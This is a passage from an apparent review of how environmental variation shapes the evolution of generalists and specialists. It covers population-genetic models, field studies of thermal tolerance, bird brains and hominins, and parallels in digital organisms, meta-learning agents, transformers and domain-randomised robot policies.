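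Bono and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested their hypothesis directly. The φ6 result could depend on the particular mutations that made those viruses generalists rather than on breadth itself. Bono and colleagues cite an *E. coli* experiment in which lineages living on the same food differed in how far they could later adapt, because they carried different mutations at neighbouring sites in one gene. The copper experiment with yeast described earlier gives the hypothesis some indirect support, because the alternating lineages usually fell short of the specialists even though adapting to high copper did no harm elsewhere.

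Draghi used simulations to show that slow adaptation can produce specialists even if the environments never change. Each population had 10,000 members, which encountered a common environment 75 per cent of the time and a rare one 25 per cent. Separate genes determined fitness in each environment, so there was no trade-off, and both fitnesses began at about half their maximum. Another gene set the chance that an individual would reject the rare environment and search again, and each new search carried a 25 per cent risk of death.

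At first, rejecting the rare environment was harmful because searching was dangerous. But fitness in the common environment rose faster because more individuals encountered it. Once fitness there was about 1.44 times as high as in the rare environment, rejection became an advantage. Specialists then seldom entered the rare environment, so selection for doing well there weakened further.

All 400 populations without recombination became specialists. With free recombination, which reshuffles genes between individuals, 204 of 400 did. Without recombination, a mutation that helps in the rare environment often arises in an individual that lacks the newest helpful mutation for the common one, and disappears when that individual's lineage is outcompeted. Recombination can bring the two mutations together in one individual.

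A generalist fully adapted to both environments would have beaten any specialist in this model, because it would not need to search. Yet in a larger set of simulations, every population that had settled on one strategy by generation 200,000 still had it 200,000 generations later. Specialists could therefore persist because their strategy, once evolved, was hard to abandon. The mechanism requires that organisms can choose where to live and that one environment is more common than the other.

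### How competition can split a population

Levins' original method leaves out frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2004) extends the method to include it. The paper keeps the fitness set but replaces the fixed contours with a boundary that passes through the population's current type. Only mutants on one side of the boundary can spread. The boundary moves whenever a mutant takes over, so a population can evolve towards a type that similar mutants can then displace.

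Howard Levene's 1953 model shows how this happens. Suppose a wood and a meadow each have room for 100 adults. Each adult leaves 20 offspring, which scatter at random over the two habitats. Offspring better suited to their habitat are more likely to survive, and the survivors compete on equal terms for its 100 places. If fitness follows the earlier example with d = 2, a specialist always survives in its own habitat and almost never in the other, while a generalist has a 13.5 per cent chance in either.

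A population of generalists produces 2,000 offspring in each habitat, and about 271 of them survive, which is more than enough to fill it. A population of meadow specialists fills the meadow but leaves the wood almost empty. The generalist therefore supports about twice as many adults, and in that sense it is the best single type.

Suppose one meadow specialist appears among the generalists. About ten of its offspring land in the meadow and survive, and they compete there with about 271 generalists for 100 places. On average about 3.6 of them get a place, so the specialists more than triple in a generation. As they become common, they compete more with one another, and their growth stops when they make up about 42 per cent of all adults.

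There are now fewer generalists, so only about 156 of their offspring survive in the wood. If a wood specialist appears, its numbers multiply about sixfold in the first generation. Eventually each specialist fills its own habitat. A remaining generalist would compete with about 1,000 specialists in each habitat and leave only 0.27 adult offspring on average. The generalists therefore disappear.

The split can also happen through small mutations. If the whole population is at z = 0, halfway between the optima, the numbers of a rare type at z multiply each generation by

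exp(−z²/2) × cosh(zd)

With d = 2, types at −0.1 and +0.1 both have an advantage of about 1.5 per cent over the middle type, whereas with d = 0.5 they have a disadvantage of about 0.4 per cent. Even with d = 2, selection favours moving towards the middle from further away. A mutant at −1.4, for example, has an advantage of about 18 per cent in a population at −1.5. Selection therefore first brings the population to the middle and then splits it in two. Rueffler and colleagues call the middle type a branching point. Such a split cannot happen in Levins' original method, where neighbouring types can never beat a type that small mutations lead towards.

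Kisdi (2001), in *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models*, gives the general condition for a split. If a share c of the places is in one habitat, the population splits when

(2d)² > 1 / (c(1 − c))

If the habitats are equal in size, specialists persist only when d exceeds 1, the value at which the fitness set develops a dent. If one habitat has 90 per cent of the places, d must exceed about 1.67. Below that threshold, a single type close to the common habitat's optimum is stable.

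Two assumptions matter most. First, each habitat supplies a fixed number of adults. If all survivors competed in one pool instead, the arithmetic mean would determine the winner. With a 60:40 division between habitats and d = 2, the specialist on the more common habitat would then displace the other, but both persist when each habitat supplies a fixed number of adults. Second, the trade-off must be strong. An earlier model used a straight-line trade-off and found that one type always takes over, but Kisdi shows that even a slight curve changes this result. So in this model, competition adds to the trade-off explanation rather than replacing it.

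The model explains how two specialists can persist together, but not how specialists and generalists coexist. Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis studied that question in 2004, with two habitats and randomly changing conditions. Rueffler and colleagues report that populations in the 2004 study could split under weak as well as strong trade-offs, sometimes into two types that were both fairly general. A strong enough trade-off always turned a stable single type into a branching point. Bono and colleagues cite the same study as an example of how evolution can limit coexistence, because gradual evolution from a simpler community may never produce one that would be stable once all its members were present.

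These models are hard to apply to particular species. In 2004 Rueffler and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the detailed shape of a life-history trade-off in a real organism, or the boundary between mutants that can spread and those that can't.

### Feast and famine

*Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* (Niimi, Furusawa and Himeoka, 2025) models microbes that compete for two foods. Each pulse brings one of the foods, and the cells grow until they use it up, then starve until the next pulse. A generalist grows at the same rate on both foods. Each specialist grows twice as fast as the generalist on one food and half as fast on the other. Cells that grow faster also die faster during famine, as researchers have observed in *E. coli*.

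When both specialists are available, the type with the higher ratio of mean growth rate to mean death rate dominates. With the formulas and values that Niimi and colleagues use, the ratios are:

| Generalist's growth rate | Generalist's ratio | Specialists' ratio | Dominant type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26.8 | 29.0 | Specialists |
| 0.8 | 35.9 | 31.0 | Generalist |

The specialists' mean growth rate is always 25 per cent higher than the generalist's. But death rates rise exponentially with growth rates, so when all types grow quickly, the specialists lose more during the famine than they gain during the feast. The trade-off between the two foods is equally strong in both rows, so its strength alone does not determine which strategy wins.

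If only one specialist is present, the generalist always wins. A lone specialist takes about four times as long to use up the food it grows slowly on, which gives the generalist time to multiply. Two specialists together use up both foods quickly.

Long or irregular gaps between pulses also help specialists. A long gap without food shrinks every population, so the type that grows fastest on the next food gets a larger share of that food. With a generalist growth rate of 0.8, specialists outnumber the generalist on average once the mean gap exceeds about 400 time units, although the generalist still has the better ratio. Specialists also persist partly because of another assumption, that cells occasionally produce offspring of a neighbouring type, which replenishes specialists when they become rare.

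The successful specialists in this model grew well on most of the available foods. With three foods, they grew well on two and poorly on the third, and with four foods, they grew well on three. Niimi and colleagues found no conditions in which specialists on a single food stably coexisted, so the model does not account for animals with diets as narrow as the koala's.

### Slow evolution towards generalism

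Butterworth and Rogers (2026), in *Slow evolution towards generalism in a model of variable dietary range*, asked what happens without a direct trade-off. In their model, foods are arranged in a circle, and each consumer eats those along one continuous stretch. Halving the width of a consumer's diet doubles the rate at which it eats each food, so when all foods are equally plentiful, diet width doesn't affect how much it eats in total. Both the position and the width of the diet can evolve, and the environment is otherwise constant.

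Species quickly divide up the foods so that all are eaten equally and diets barely overlap. Many divisions are possible, such as five species that each eat a fifth of the foods, or one species with a broad diet and several with narrow ones. Selection barely favors one division over another, so the community then changes slowly and mostly by chance.

Chance favours generalists because a species' population is proportional to the width of its diet. A species that eats a tenth of the foods has a quarter as many members as one that eats four-tenths, so it is more likely to die out by chance. Its neighbours can then widen their diets to take over its food, which increases their populations and makes them less likely to die out. The most durable outcome is a single species that eats everything.

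Specialists can last longer if the position of a diet evolves faster than its width. Butterworth and Rogers started simulations with five equal species and removed one. The survivors widened their diets to fill the gap when width evolved ten times faster than position, but a new species evolved in the gap when position evolved ten times faster than width. Specialists also last longer in larger populations, where chance extinctions are rarer, so they could persist for a very long time even if generalists would eventually replace them.

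## Do generalists prevail in variable places and times in the wild?

If changing conditions favour generalists, species from variable places should tolerate a wider range of conditions than species from stable ones, and generalist lineages should outlast specialist ones when the climate shifts. Biologists test these predictions by comparing living and fossil species, which lets them cover far more species and much longer periods than laboratory evolution experiments do. But nobody assigns species to climates at random, so a pattern that fits the theory may have another cause.

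### Tolerance of heat and cold

In 1967 the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that mountain passes are effectively "higher" for animals in the tropics. If a temperate valley ranges from 0 to 25 °C over the year and the pass above it from −10 to 15 °C, an animal from the valley already copes with much of what it would meet on the pass. But if a tropical valley stays between 23 and 29 °C and its pass between 11 and 17 °C, an animal that tries to cross meets temperatures that the valley never has. Janzen expected species in such steady climates to evolve narrow temperature tolerances. According to *Beyond Janzen's Hypothesis*, this would make tropical mountains stronger barriers to movement and help explain why the species found there change so much with altitude.

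Biologists measure tolerance breadth as the difference between the highest and lowest temperatures an animal can tolerate. *Effect of temperature acclimation period on upper thermal tolerance* cites a worldwide analysis of 341 species of ectotherms, animals whose body temperature depends on their surroundings, in which temperate species had greater breadth than tropical ones. *A Cross‐Climate Comparison of Molecular Phenology in Three Tropical and Temperate Trees* summarises similar results for insects, amphibians, reptiles and fish, and *The thermal breadth of temperate and tropical freshwater insects* also supports Janzen's prediction. The direction of the difference is therefore well established and agrees with Lynch and Gabriel's model, in which the best breadth increases with the variation an organism experiences.

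Temperate regions are colder as well as more seasonal, however, and cold alone might produce the same pattern. Under the heat-invariant hypothesis, the upper limit of heat tolerance hardly changes from one climate to another. Suppose a tropical lizard tolerates 12 to 42 °C and a temperate one 2 to 42 °C. The temperate lizard's breadth is 10 degrees greater, but only because it survives colder winters. Cold tropical mountaintops, where the seasons differ little, would help separate the effect of cold from the effect of variation.

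*Heat Tolerance and Its Plasticity in Freshwater and Marine Fishes* (Verberk, Henry and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 3,000 measurements of heat tolerance from over 500 species with the water temperatures where the fish live. Extremes and seasonal swings in water temperature explained differences in heat tolerance better than latitude did. This is a more direct test than comparing tropical and temperate species, but it covers only the upper limit of the temperatures a fish can tolerate, not the breadth of the range.

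An animal may also experience less variation than a weather station records. Lizards move between sun and shade, and *Janzen’s Hypothesis Meets the Bogert Effect* treats this behavior as a second influence on how tolerance evolves. *Microclimate buffering and thermal tolerance across elevations in a tropical butterfly* examines whether forests shelter the animals inside them from extremes. Because of plasticity, an animal caught after a hot month may tolerate more heat than its relatives without differing from them genetically. *Phenotypic plasticity underlies seasonal and latitudinal variation in thermal tolerance* attributes differences among populations of an Australian bee to plasticity. The differences were small. In summer, the populations' average heat tolerance ranged from 46.0 °C to 47.1 °C. To find out whether a species has evolved a broader tolerance, researchers need to keep it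 and its relatives at the same temperatures before testing them, ideally for a generation or more.

### Selection and sorting

Even if species in variable places are broader, they may not have evolved that breadth in response to the variation. Selection can make a lineage broader by favouring its broader members, but narrow lineages may also die out while broad ones survive unchanged, which is called sorting. Suppose five species each tolerate a range of 20 degrees and another five tolerate 40, so the average is 30. If a harsh period kills four of the narrow species, the survivors' average is about 37, although no species has changed. Broad species may also evolve elsewhere and move in later.

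The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba applied this kind of reasoning to mammals in her resource-use hypothesis. For her, a specialist lives in only one biome, a major type of habitat such as rainforest or desert. When the climate shifts, a biome may shrink and break into fragments. The specialists in some fragments die out, while those in others are isolated long enough to become new species. A generalist can live in the land between the fragments, so its populations stay in contact. Vrba therefore expected specialists to go extinct and form new species faster than generalists.

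Rapid speciation is another possible reason why specialists persist. Suppose there are 100 specialist and 100 generalist species. Over a million years, 30 of the specialists die out and 40 new ones form, while 5 of the generalists die out and 15 new ones form. Both groups grow to 110, so generalists still make up half of all the species, even though a typical generalist species lasts much longer.

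Researchers have found faster speciation among biome specialists in ruminants, squirrels and swallowtail butterflies. They have also found more specialists than chance would produce in mammals, turtles and butterflies, particularly in biomes at climatic extremes, such as rainforest and desert, which past climate cycles repeatedly broke up. Evidence on extinction is harder to obtain because family trees of living species omit lineages that left no survivors. Fast speciation could also be a cause of specialization rather than a result of it. A new species often starts with a small range, which is likely to lie within a single biome, so a group that splits quickly for any reason will contain many species that count as specialists.

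### Large brains and variable climates

A bird that switches foods when snow covers the ground shows fast, reversible plasticity. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals change their behaviour in this way, even though they use more energy and take longer to grow. Biologists usually test the hypothesis with relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a brain is than expected for the animal's body size.

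Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the skulls of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species. They used 15 years of satellite data to estimate how long snow lay in each species' range and how much plant growth there varied within and between years. Among species that stay in one region all year, those in more variable places had larger brains for their body size. This held after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry, diet, habitat, social life and the length of development.

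Body size accounted for most of the variation in brain size. Environmental variation accounted for only 4 per cent overall, but for 19 per cent among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44 per cent among owls. Migratory birds, which avoid the winter by leaving, showed no link between brain size and seasonal variation, and those that travelled further had smaller brains. This fits the hypothesis, but also the idea that long flights leave less energy for brain tissue.

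Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, tested whether large brains help keep bird populations stable in variable climates. They used annual counts of 126 species of North American land birds to estimate how much each population fluctuated. Species with small brains for their body size had less stable populations in more variable climates, while those with relatively large brains had fairly stable populations everywhere. A statistical model that also included lifespan, migration and other traits accounted for 22 per cent of the differences in stability. The result was similar but less certain among 27 species whose numbers had no long-term trend.

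Fristoe and colleagues then asked whether lineages evolved large brains before or after moving into variable climates. For 1,288 non-migratory species, they estimated how often lineages had switched between small and large brains and between stable and variable climates. Lineages in variable climates did not switch from small to large brains more often than those in stable climates, so variable climates do not appear to have driven the evolution of large brains. But large-brained lineages moved into variable climates more often than small-brained ones did. Parrots, bowerbirds and hornbills evolved large brains with no apparent history in especially variable climates.

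Sayol and colleagues had interpreted their own bird family tree differently, as consistent with brains growing larger after birds moved from the tropics to temperate regions. They acknowledged that their method could not exclude the opposite order, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fristoe and colleagues tested the order directly, so their answer is better supported. But they had to classify brains as "large" or "small" and climates as "stable" or "variable", and they inferred where ancestors lived from where their descendants live today. They also point out that some large-brained birds may have stayed put while their surroundings became more variable and other species disappeared, which would be sorting rather than colonisation.

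Species that people have introduced to new places provide a separate test, because their brain size evolved before the move. *Smart Moves* reports that in six of seven regions of the world, introduced amphibians and reptiles with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. In Australasia, those with smaller brains did better, perhaps because food is scarce there and a large brain takes a lot of energy to maintain.

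The average relationship in birds also obscures a split between large-brained and small-brained species. Fristoe and Botero (2019) examined 1,280 non-migratory species in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*. In the coldest and most variable climates, brains that were large or small relative to body size were both more common than in random samples of the world's birds, and intermediate ones were almost absent. The small-brained species include grouse, which eat buds, twigs and conifer needles. Birds that live this way tend to have large bodies, lay many eggs, and have a large gut to digest food that is low in quality but available all winter.

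Grouse therefore live in one of the most variable climates on Earth by specialising on food that hardly varies. The absence of birds with medium-sized brains resembles the dent in Levins' fitness set. Such a bird may be too inflexible to find good food in winter, yet need too much energy to live on needles. Fristoe and Botero found trade-offs between brain size, diet and egg production that fit this explanation, but they did not measure the fitness of birds with different brain sizes.

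It is also uncertain how well relative brain size measures flexibility. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which performance on self-control tests was related to absolute brain size but only weakly to relative brain size. Studies of behaviour itself have had mixed results. *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* cites one study in which primates from more variable climates invented new behaviours more often, and a repeat with more species that did not confirm the result.

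### Did an unstable climate make humans adaptable?

In the 1990s the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed that habitat instability itself had favoured adaptable hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). Older accounts of human evolution had emphasised a single change in habitat, such as the spread of open grassland. In Potts's account, which he calls variability selection, an adaptable type can have lower fitness than a specialist in any particular habitat but still prevail in the long run because the habitat keeps changing.

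Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, made this more precise. A slow wobble in the Earth's axis produces wet and dry cycles of about 20,000 years in tropical East Africa. The swings are larger when the Earth's orbit is less circular. Potts and Faith used the known history of the orbit to divide the past five million years into stages of high and low variability. They expected the main changes in hominin evolution to fall within the eight high-variability stages that lasted more than 192,000 years each.

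The variability of dust in the Arabian Sea and of dark mud layers in the Mediterranean rose and fell at roughly the predicted times, and sediments from five African basins where hominins lived also fitted the predictions. Potts and Faith then looked at the dates of the first and last known appearances of the major hominin lineages, new kinds of tools, and movements into new regions. These events fell in the eight long stages more often than expected by chance. Pollen from the Nihewan Basin in China suggested that early toolmakers there lived in a wide range of habitats, as one would expect if they were already adaptable.

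The association in time is weaker evidence than it may appear. The oldest known fossil of a species can be much younger than the species, and a new find can move its first appearance into a different stage. Last appearances are extinctions, so a cluster of first and last appearances could result from sorting as easily as from selection for adaptability. In *Rethinking the ecological drivers of hominin evolution*, Faith, Du and colleagues (2021) later argued that matching climate records to evolutionary events is a poor way to establish causes, however detailed the records become.

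Other evidence has not settled the matter. According to Colorado State University's *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought*, a team led by geoscientist Andrew Cohen found that climate variability and species turnover may not be closely related. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* compares human milestones with a climate record covering 620,000 years. It describes long, steady, humid periods that may have suited hominins, and shorter dry and unstable ones that put them under stress. If steady periods can help hominins spread and unstable ones can push them to adapt, the date of almost any milestone will fit one or the other. van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, find that how fast new hominin species formed depended on how many already existed,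 which suggests that competition mattered as well as climate.

Hominins' surroundings may also have changed less than the climate did. *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity* reports that the mix of plants around Lake Olduvai in Tanzania stayed much the same through wet and dry phases, so food from plants was probably steadier than the rainfall. This evidence comes from one place and a short part of the record, but it is a problem for any argument that assumes resources changed whenever the climate did.

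The slow pace of the cycles is a further difficulty for variability selection. With 20 years to a generation, half of a 20,000-year cycle is about 500 generations. If adaptability lowers fitness by 1 per cent while conditions are steady, adaptable individuals become about 150 times rarer relative to specialists over that half-cycle. Selection within a population would nearly eliminate them before the climate turned. Variability selection works better if the unstable stages also brought larger changes from year to year or within a lifetime. In a genetic model by Grove (2011), a generalist or "versatilist" type competed with two opposed specialists and took over when the environment followed a smooth, regular wave. Slow swings could also act by sorting whole populations or lineages. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* describes a process over many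 thousands of years in which those without traits that protect them in the worst periods die out.

Fossil skulls provide some evidence on selection and sorting, at least for brain size. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that hominin brains appeared to grow over time because larger-brained species outlasted smaller-brained ones, while each species stayed much the same. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite later work by Andrew Du and colleagues, who attributed most of the increase to change within lineages, from 64 to 88 per cent depending on how many species one recognises. The number of species matters because splitting one long-lived species into two turns change within it into a difference between species. These results do not show that a variable climate caused the change, or that a larger brain always meant a broader way of life.

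Ben‐Dor and Barkai argue that variability selection cannot explain why brains kept growing and people travelled ever further for stone, because climate swings have no direction. They add that other African mammals lived through the same swings without changing in the same way, and that the hypothesis does not explain where the energy for a larger brain came from.

The first objection depends on the pattern of the swings. If they had grown steadily larger, Lynch and Gabriel's model would predict ever greater breadth. But Potts and Faith's stages alternate between high and low variability, so they have to explain why hominins kept their adaptability in the calm periods. Potts appears to rely on culture, since people can pass on what they have learned. The second objection shows that variation was not sufficient, but it may still have contributed. Crows and grouse respond to the same winters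 in opposite ways, and hominins that already walked upright and ate a mixed diet may have responded differently from antelopes. Ben‐Dor and Barkai also have a rival explanation, in which hunters killed off large animals and then needed more skill to catch smaller ones. Their criteria favour this kind of cause, which a lineage creates through its own activity.

### Does variation explain too much?

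In *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond lists traits that biologists have explained as adaptations to varied or changing environments, including sex, movement, cannibalism, cooperation, multicellular bodies, stable body chemistry, plasticity, cognition, large brains and cultural learning. Environmental variation may not explain any of these traits very well if it is used to explain so many.

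Desmond argues that variation is too vague a cause, because every environment varies. Even a wolf adapted to "mountains" is adapted to a particular pattern of changing altitude, vegetation and prey. Calling a trait an adaptation to variation therefore rules out almost nothing. The claim becomes informative when a biologist specifies the pattern: how often each condition occurs, how long it lasts relative to a lifetime, how reliable the cues are, how closely one generation's conditions resemble the next's, and how badly a specialist does in the wrong conditions.

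By this standard, Janzen's hypothesis is strong because it specifies the variable, the kind of variation and the trait that should respond. The cognitive buffer hypothesis is weaker. Fristoe and colleagues note that parrots and hornbills live in steady climates but have to track fruit that ripens at different times in different places. One could defend the hypothesis by counting this as variation too, but they warn that this would lump together quite different demands, such as long-term memory and solving new problems.

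Desmond also separates traits that evolved because a pattern of variation favoured them from traits that let an organism exploit something new. Some bark beetles, for example, attack living trees in large groups and overwhelm defences that would defeat a single beetle. Cooperation gave them a resource that other beetles could not use. In Desmond's view this was not at first natural selection, because the two kinds of beetle no longer shared an environment. That is debatable, since most biologists would call it selection if cooperating beetles leave more offspring than solitary ones in the same forest. But the distinction fits the birds well. A parrot's large brain may help it live in a variable climate even if it evolved for finding fruit in a steady one.

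## Do agents trained in varied settings become generalists?

Researchers who work with computer programs can assign each population to an environment and switch off its ability to respond to cues, which field biologists cannot do. Their experiments show that varied training often, but not always, produces generalists. An agent may settle on one behaviour that works fairly well everywhere, or learn to recognise each setting and adapt to it. If its tasks interfere with one another, it may also do worse on each than a specialist would.

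### Digital organisms that sense their environment

Avida is a software platform in which small self-copying programs compete for space. Each program's genome is a list of instructions, and copying errors act as mutations. *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments* (Lalejini et al., 2021) uses Avida to compare programs that could sense their environment with programs that could not.

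The environment alternated between two states every 15 to 20 generations. In one state, a program ran twice as fast for each of three logic functions it performed and half as fast for each of three others. The other state reversed these effects. A program that performs only the first three functions runs at 8 times its basic speed in one state and an eighth of it in the other, while a program that performs all six runs at its basic speed in both. Every fixed set of functions has a geometric mean speed equal to the program's basic speed, so neither specialists nor fixed generalists have a long-run advantage. A plastic program that always performs the right three functions runs at 8 times its basic speed throughout. According to *avidaR*, a guide to a database of these programs, plasticity makes them slower to replicate, but the delay would have to be very long to cancel an eightfold gain.

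Earlier Avida experiments had shown that plasticity can evolve in this kind of environment. To study what happens after it evolves, Lalejini and colleagues founded new populations with perfectly plastic programs and followed them for another 30,000 to 40,000 generations, alongside populations that could not sense the environment and populations in a constant environment.

The populations without sensing evolved one set of functions after another, as new mutations spread following each change, rather than settling on a generalist. The researchers also checked whether these programs hedged by having genomes in which mutations easily changed the phenotype, but mutations changed it less often than in the other treatments.

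This constant readaptation destroyed other abilities. In a second experiment, the researchers added 71 functions that always raised a program's speed by 10 per cent. Lineages without sensing discovered more of these functions than plastic lineages did, but finished with fewer because they kept losing them. In 97 per cent of the losses, the program's original six functions changed at the same time. Mutations that removed a newly harmful function had probably broken a useful one too. Plastic lineages, like those in a constant environment, rarely lost functions.

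### Learning not to learn

In Avida, evolution supplies the whole response to a cue. Developers can also train an agent to learn for itself, which they call meta-learning. Training slowly adjusts a neural network's weights (its stored settings) over thousands of tasks, and the network's short-term memory lets it adjust its behavior within each task. The weights resemble a genotype, and the changes in memory resemble a plastic response. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when this training produces an agent that learns and when it produces one with a fixed response.

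In their simplest task, an agent chooses between two levers T times, where T is its lifetime. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The risky lever's average reward is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σₚ, which measures how uncertain the environment is. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of σₗ, which measures how hard the average is to learn.

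If an agent first tries the risky lever n times and then uses whichever lever seems better, its expected total payout is

−n + (T − n) × E[max(m, 0)]

where m is its best estimate of the risky lever's average after n tries, and E averages over all possible lifetimes. The first term is the loss from trying the lever, and the second is the benefit of what the agent has learned. The formula gives the following results.

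| Uncertainty (σₚ) | Noise (σₗ) | Lifetime (T) | Best number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the risky lever is the better one in about 16 per cent of lifetimes. An agent with a lifetime of 100 should try it, but one with a lifetime of 20 has too little time left to benefit. In the third row, knowing the average would be as useful as in the first, but the payouts are too noisy for the agent to learn it in time. In the last row, the risky lever is better in only about one lifetime in 2,300.

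Lange and Sprekeler trained networks with memory under many combinations of uncertainty, noise and lifetime, and the networks behaved much as the theory predicts. When learning gave no advantage, they always chose the safe lever, even in lifetimes when the risky one was better. The researchers then trained 1,000 networks from different starting points under conditions where learning was only slightly better than not learning. Although all of these networks were trained on the same set of tasks, some learned to explore, while others never tried the risky lever.

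A second task used a maze with a small reward in a fixed place, a medium one in any of five places and a large one in any of eleven. Agents with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Agents did worse when their lifetime in testing was longer or shorter than in training.

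These results agree with the biological models of delayed commitment, in which an animal should wait for information only if it will have enough time to use it. A fixed response can be best in a highly variable environment, even if adapting correctly would bring a large benefit. The tasks are very simple, but this is a close test of the biological theory because the researchers varied uncertainty, difficulty and lifetime separately.

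### Stored knowledge or examples in the prompt

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can use knowledge stored in their weights or adapt to examples in the prompt. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare the first with genetic evolution and the second with plasticity. They trained small transformers on two tasks, predicting points on a wave and labelling handwritten characters, and varied how quickly the correct answers changed during training and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. They then gave each model examples that contradicted the current task and measured whether its answers followed the prompt or its weights.

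The models mostly relied on their weights when the task was stable, but they relied on the prompt when the task changed often and the examples were reliable. This matches the biological prediction and the results of the salt-lake algae experiment.

The one exception was the character task, where models given examples that were always right continued to rely on the prompt even if the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to keep using the prompt, or that memorising the labels of 1,623 characters was too hard. To test difficulty, they reduced the number of characters to 100 in an almost stable environment with mostly reliable examples. The models then began by memorising labels and switched to the prompt later, whereas models with the full set had favoured the prompt from the start. An agent's behaviour partway through training may therefore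 reflect which strategy is easier to learn rather than which is better.

### Cautious robots and adaptive robots

Engineers often train robots in simulators, but a policy that works in one simulator may fail on a real robot because the friction, weights or lighting differ. Domain randomisation addresses this by changing such properties at random during training. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, writes the aim as finding the policy π that maximises

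E[J(π, ξ)]

where J is the policy's expected score in a simulator with properties ξ, and E averages over the chosen range of properties. This is an arithmetic mean, like the one that applies under individual-level variation in biology. A policy can therefore do very badly in a rare setting and still have the highest score.

An automatic version of the method widens the range of properties as the policy improves. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) used this version to train a robot hand entirely in simulation. Policies with memory showed signs that they had learned to adapt during use, although the researchers had not programmed a separate learning method for this.

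Memory can be essential for a single controller to work across different systems. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two systems. In one, each value is 1.1 times the last, and in the other it is −1.1 times the last, so without control both grow without limit. A controller that adds k times the current value changes the multipliers to 1.1 + k and −1.1 + k. Stability requires both to be between −1 and 1, and no choice of k achieves this. But a controller that subtracts 0.21 times the previous value stabilises both systems. Without control, each system multiplies by 1.21 over two steps, so the previous value indicates which way to push in either case. The controller can therefore use one fixed rule without identifying the system, but it has to remember the previous value.

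In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed policy with adaptive ones on a real robot arm. The arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and a metal weight changed how the block turned. The fixed policy had trained with the weight in many positions but received no information about the weight's position. The other policies received an estimate of the block's centre of mass.

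| Information about the centre of mass | Success, weight at top | Success, weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed policy) | 24% | 79% |
| Estimate from pushing the block | 14% | 79% |
| Estimate from images | 5% | 92% |
| Both estimates combined | 57% | 100% |
| True value | 90% | 96% |

With the weight at the top, the policy given the true value did far better than the fixed policy, but policies with a single poor estimate did no better than the fixed one, and perhaps worse. Each policy had only 21 attempts in this condition, so the difference between 24 and 14 per cent is two successes. The estimate from images was about 2 centimetres too low. The estimate from pushing improved with contact, but the first few pushes came before it was accurate and could move the block into situations not covered in the policy's training. A plastic organism faces the same two problems when its cue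 is unreliable or its response takes too long.

When the robot pushed a hammer instead, the fixed policy and the policy with combined estimates both succeeded in all 15 attempts. Adaptation helps little if one behaviour works across the whole range. Wang and colleagues note that policies trained by domain randomisation often fall back on averaged behaviour, which corresponds to a fixed generalist. Randomisation can still matter for an agent with memory. *VIRAL* (2025) reports that humanoid robot policies that used a history of observations did better than those that used only the latest one. Removing all visual randomisation from training cut success by 35 per cent. Those tests took place in a simulator with all the randomisation switched on, so they measured how well the policies handled the kinds of variation that training had left out.

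### One policy for many bodies

Some recent policies can control robots they never trained on. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a walking policy trained on many computer-generated legged robots with varied physical properties. The policy has a long memory and adapts to an unfamiliar body within seconds. *OmniAct* (2026) reports an object-handling policy trained on a million generated robot arms. In simulation, this policy did better on unseen arms than every rival, including policies built for particular robots. It also matched or beat its rivals on the robots they had trained on, although it had not trained on those robots itself.

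Among these agents, OmniAct is the closest parallel to the laboratory generalists that matched specialists in the specialists' own environments. But OmniAct and the policies it was compared with also differed in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied training. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which one policy for 12 humanoid robots reached about 85 per cent of the score of specialists trained on each robot. But after further training on a single robot, the generalist scored about 10 per cent higher than that robot's specialist.

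*Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) uses a model of evolution to propose why training on one set of conditions might help with new ones. In every generation, each member of a population faces its own randomly drawn small environment. Some features stay the same across these environments, and others vary. Specialists exploit the variable features and have higher average fitness, while generalists rely on the constant ones and have steadier fitness.

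In a very large population, the specialists should win because individual luck averages out. In a population of N members, their equations instead favour the genotype with the highest value of approximately

f − V/(Nf̄)

where f is the genotype's mean fitness, V is the variance of its fitness across environments, and f̄ is the population's mean fitness. The penalty for variance is small, but in simulations with 128 members it was enough to make generalists much more common.

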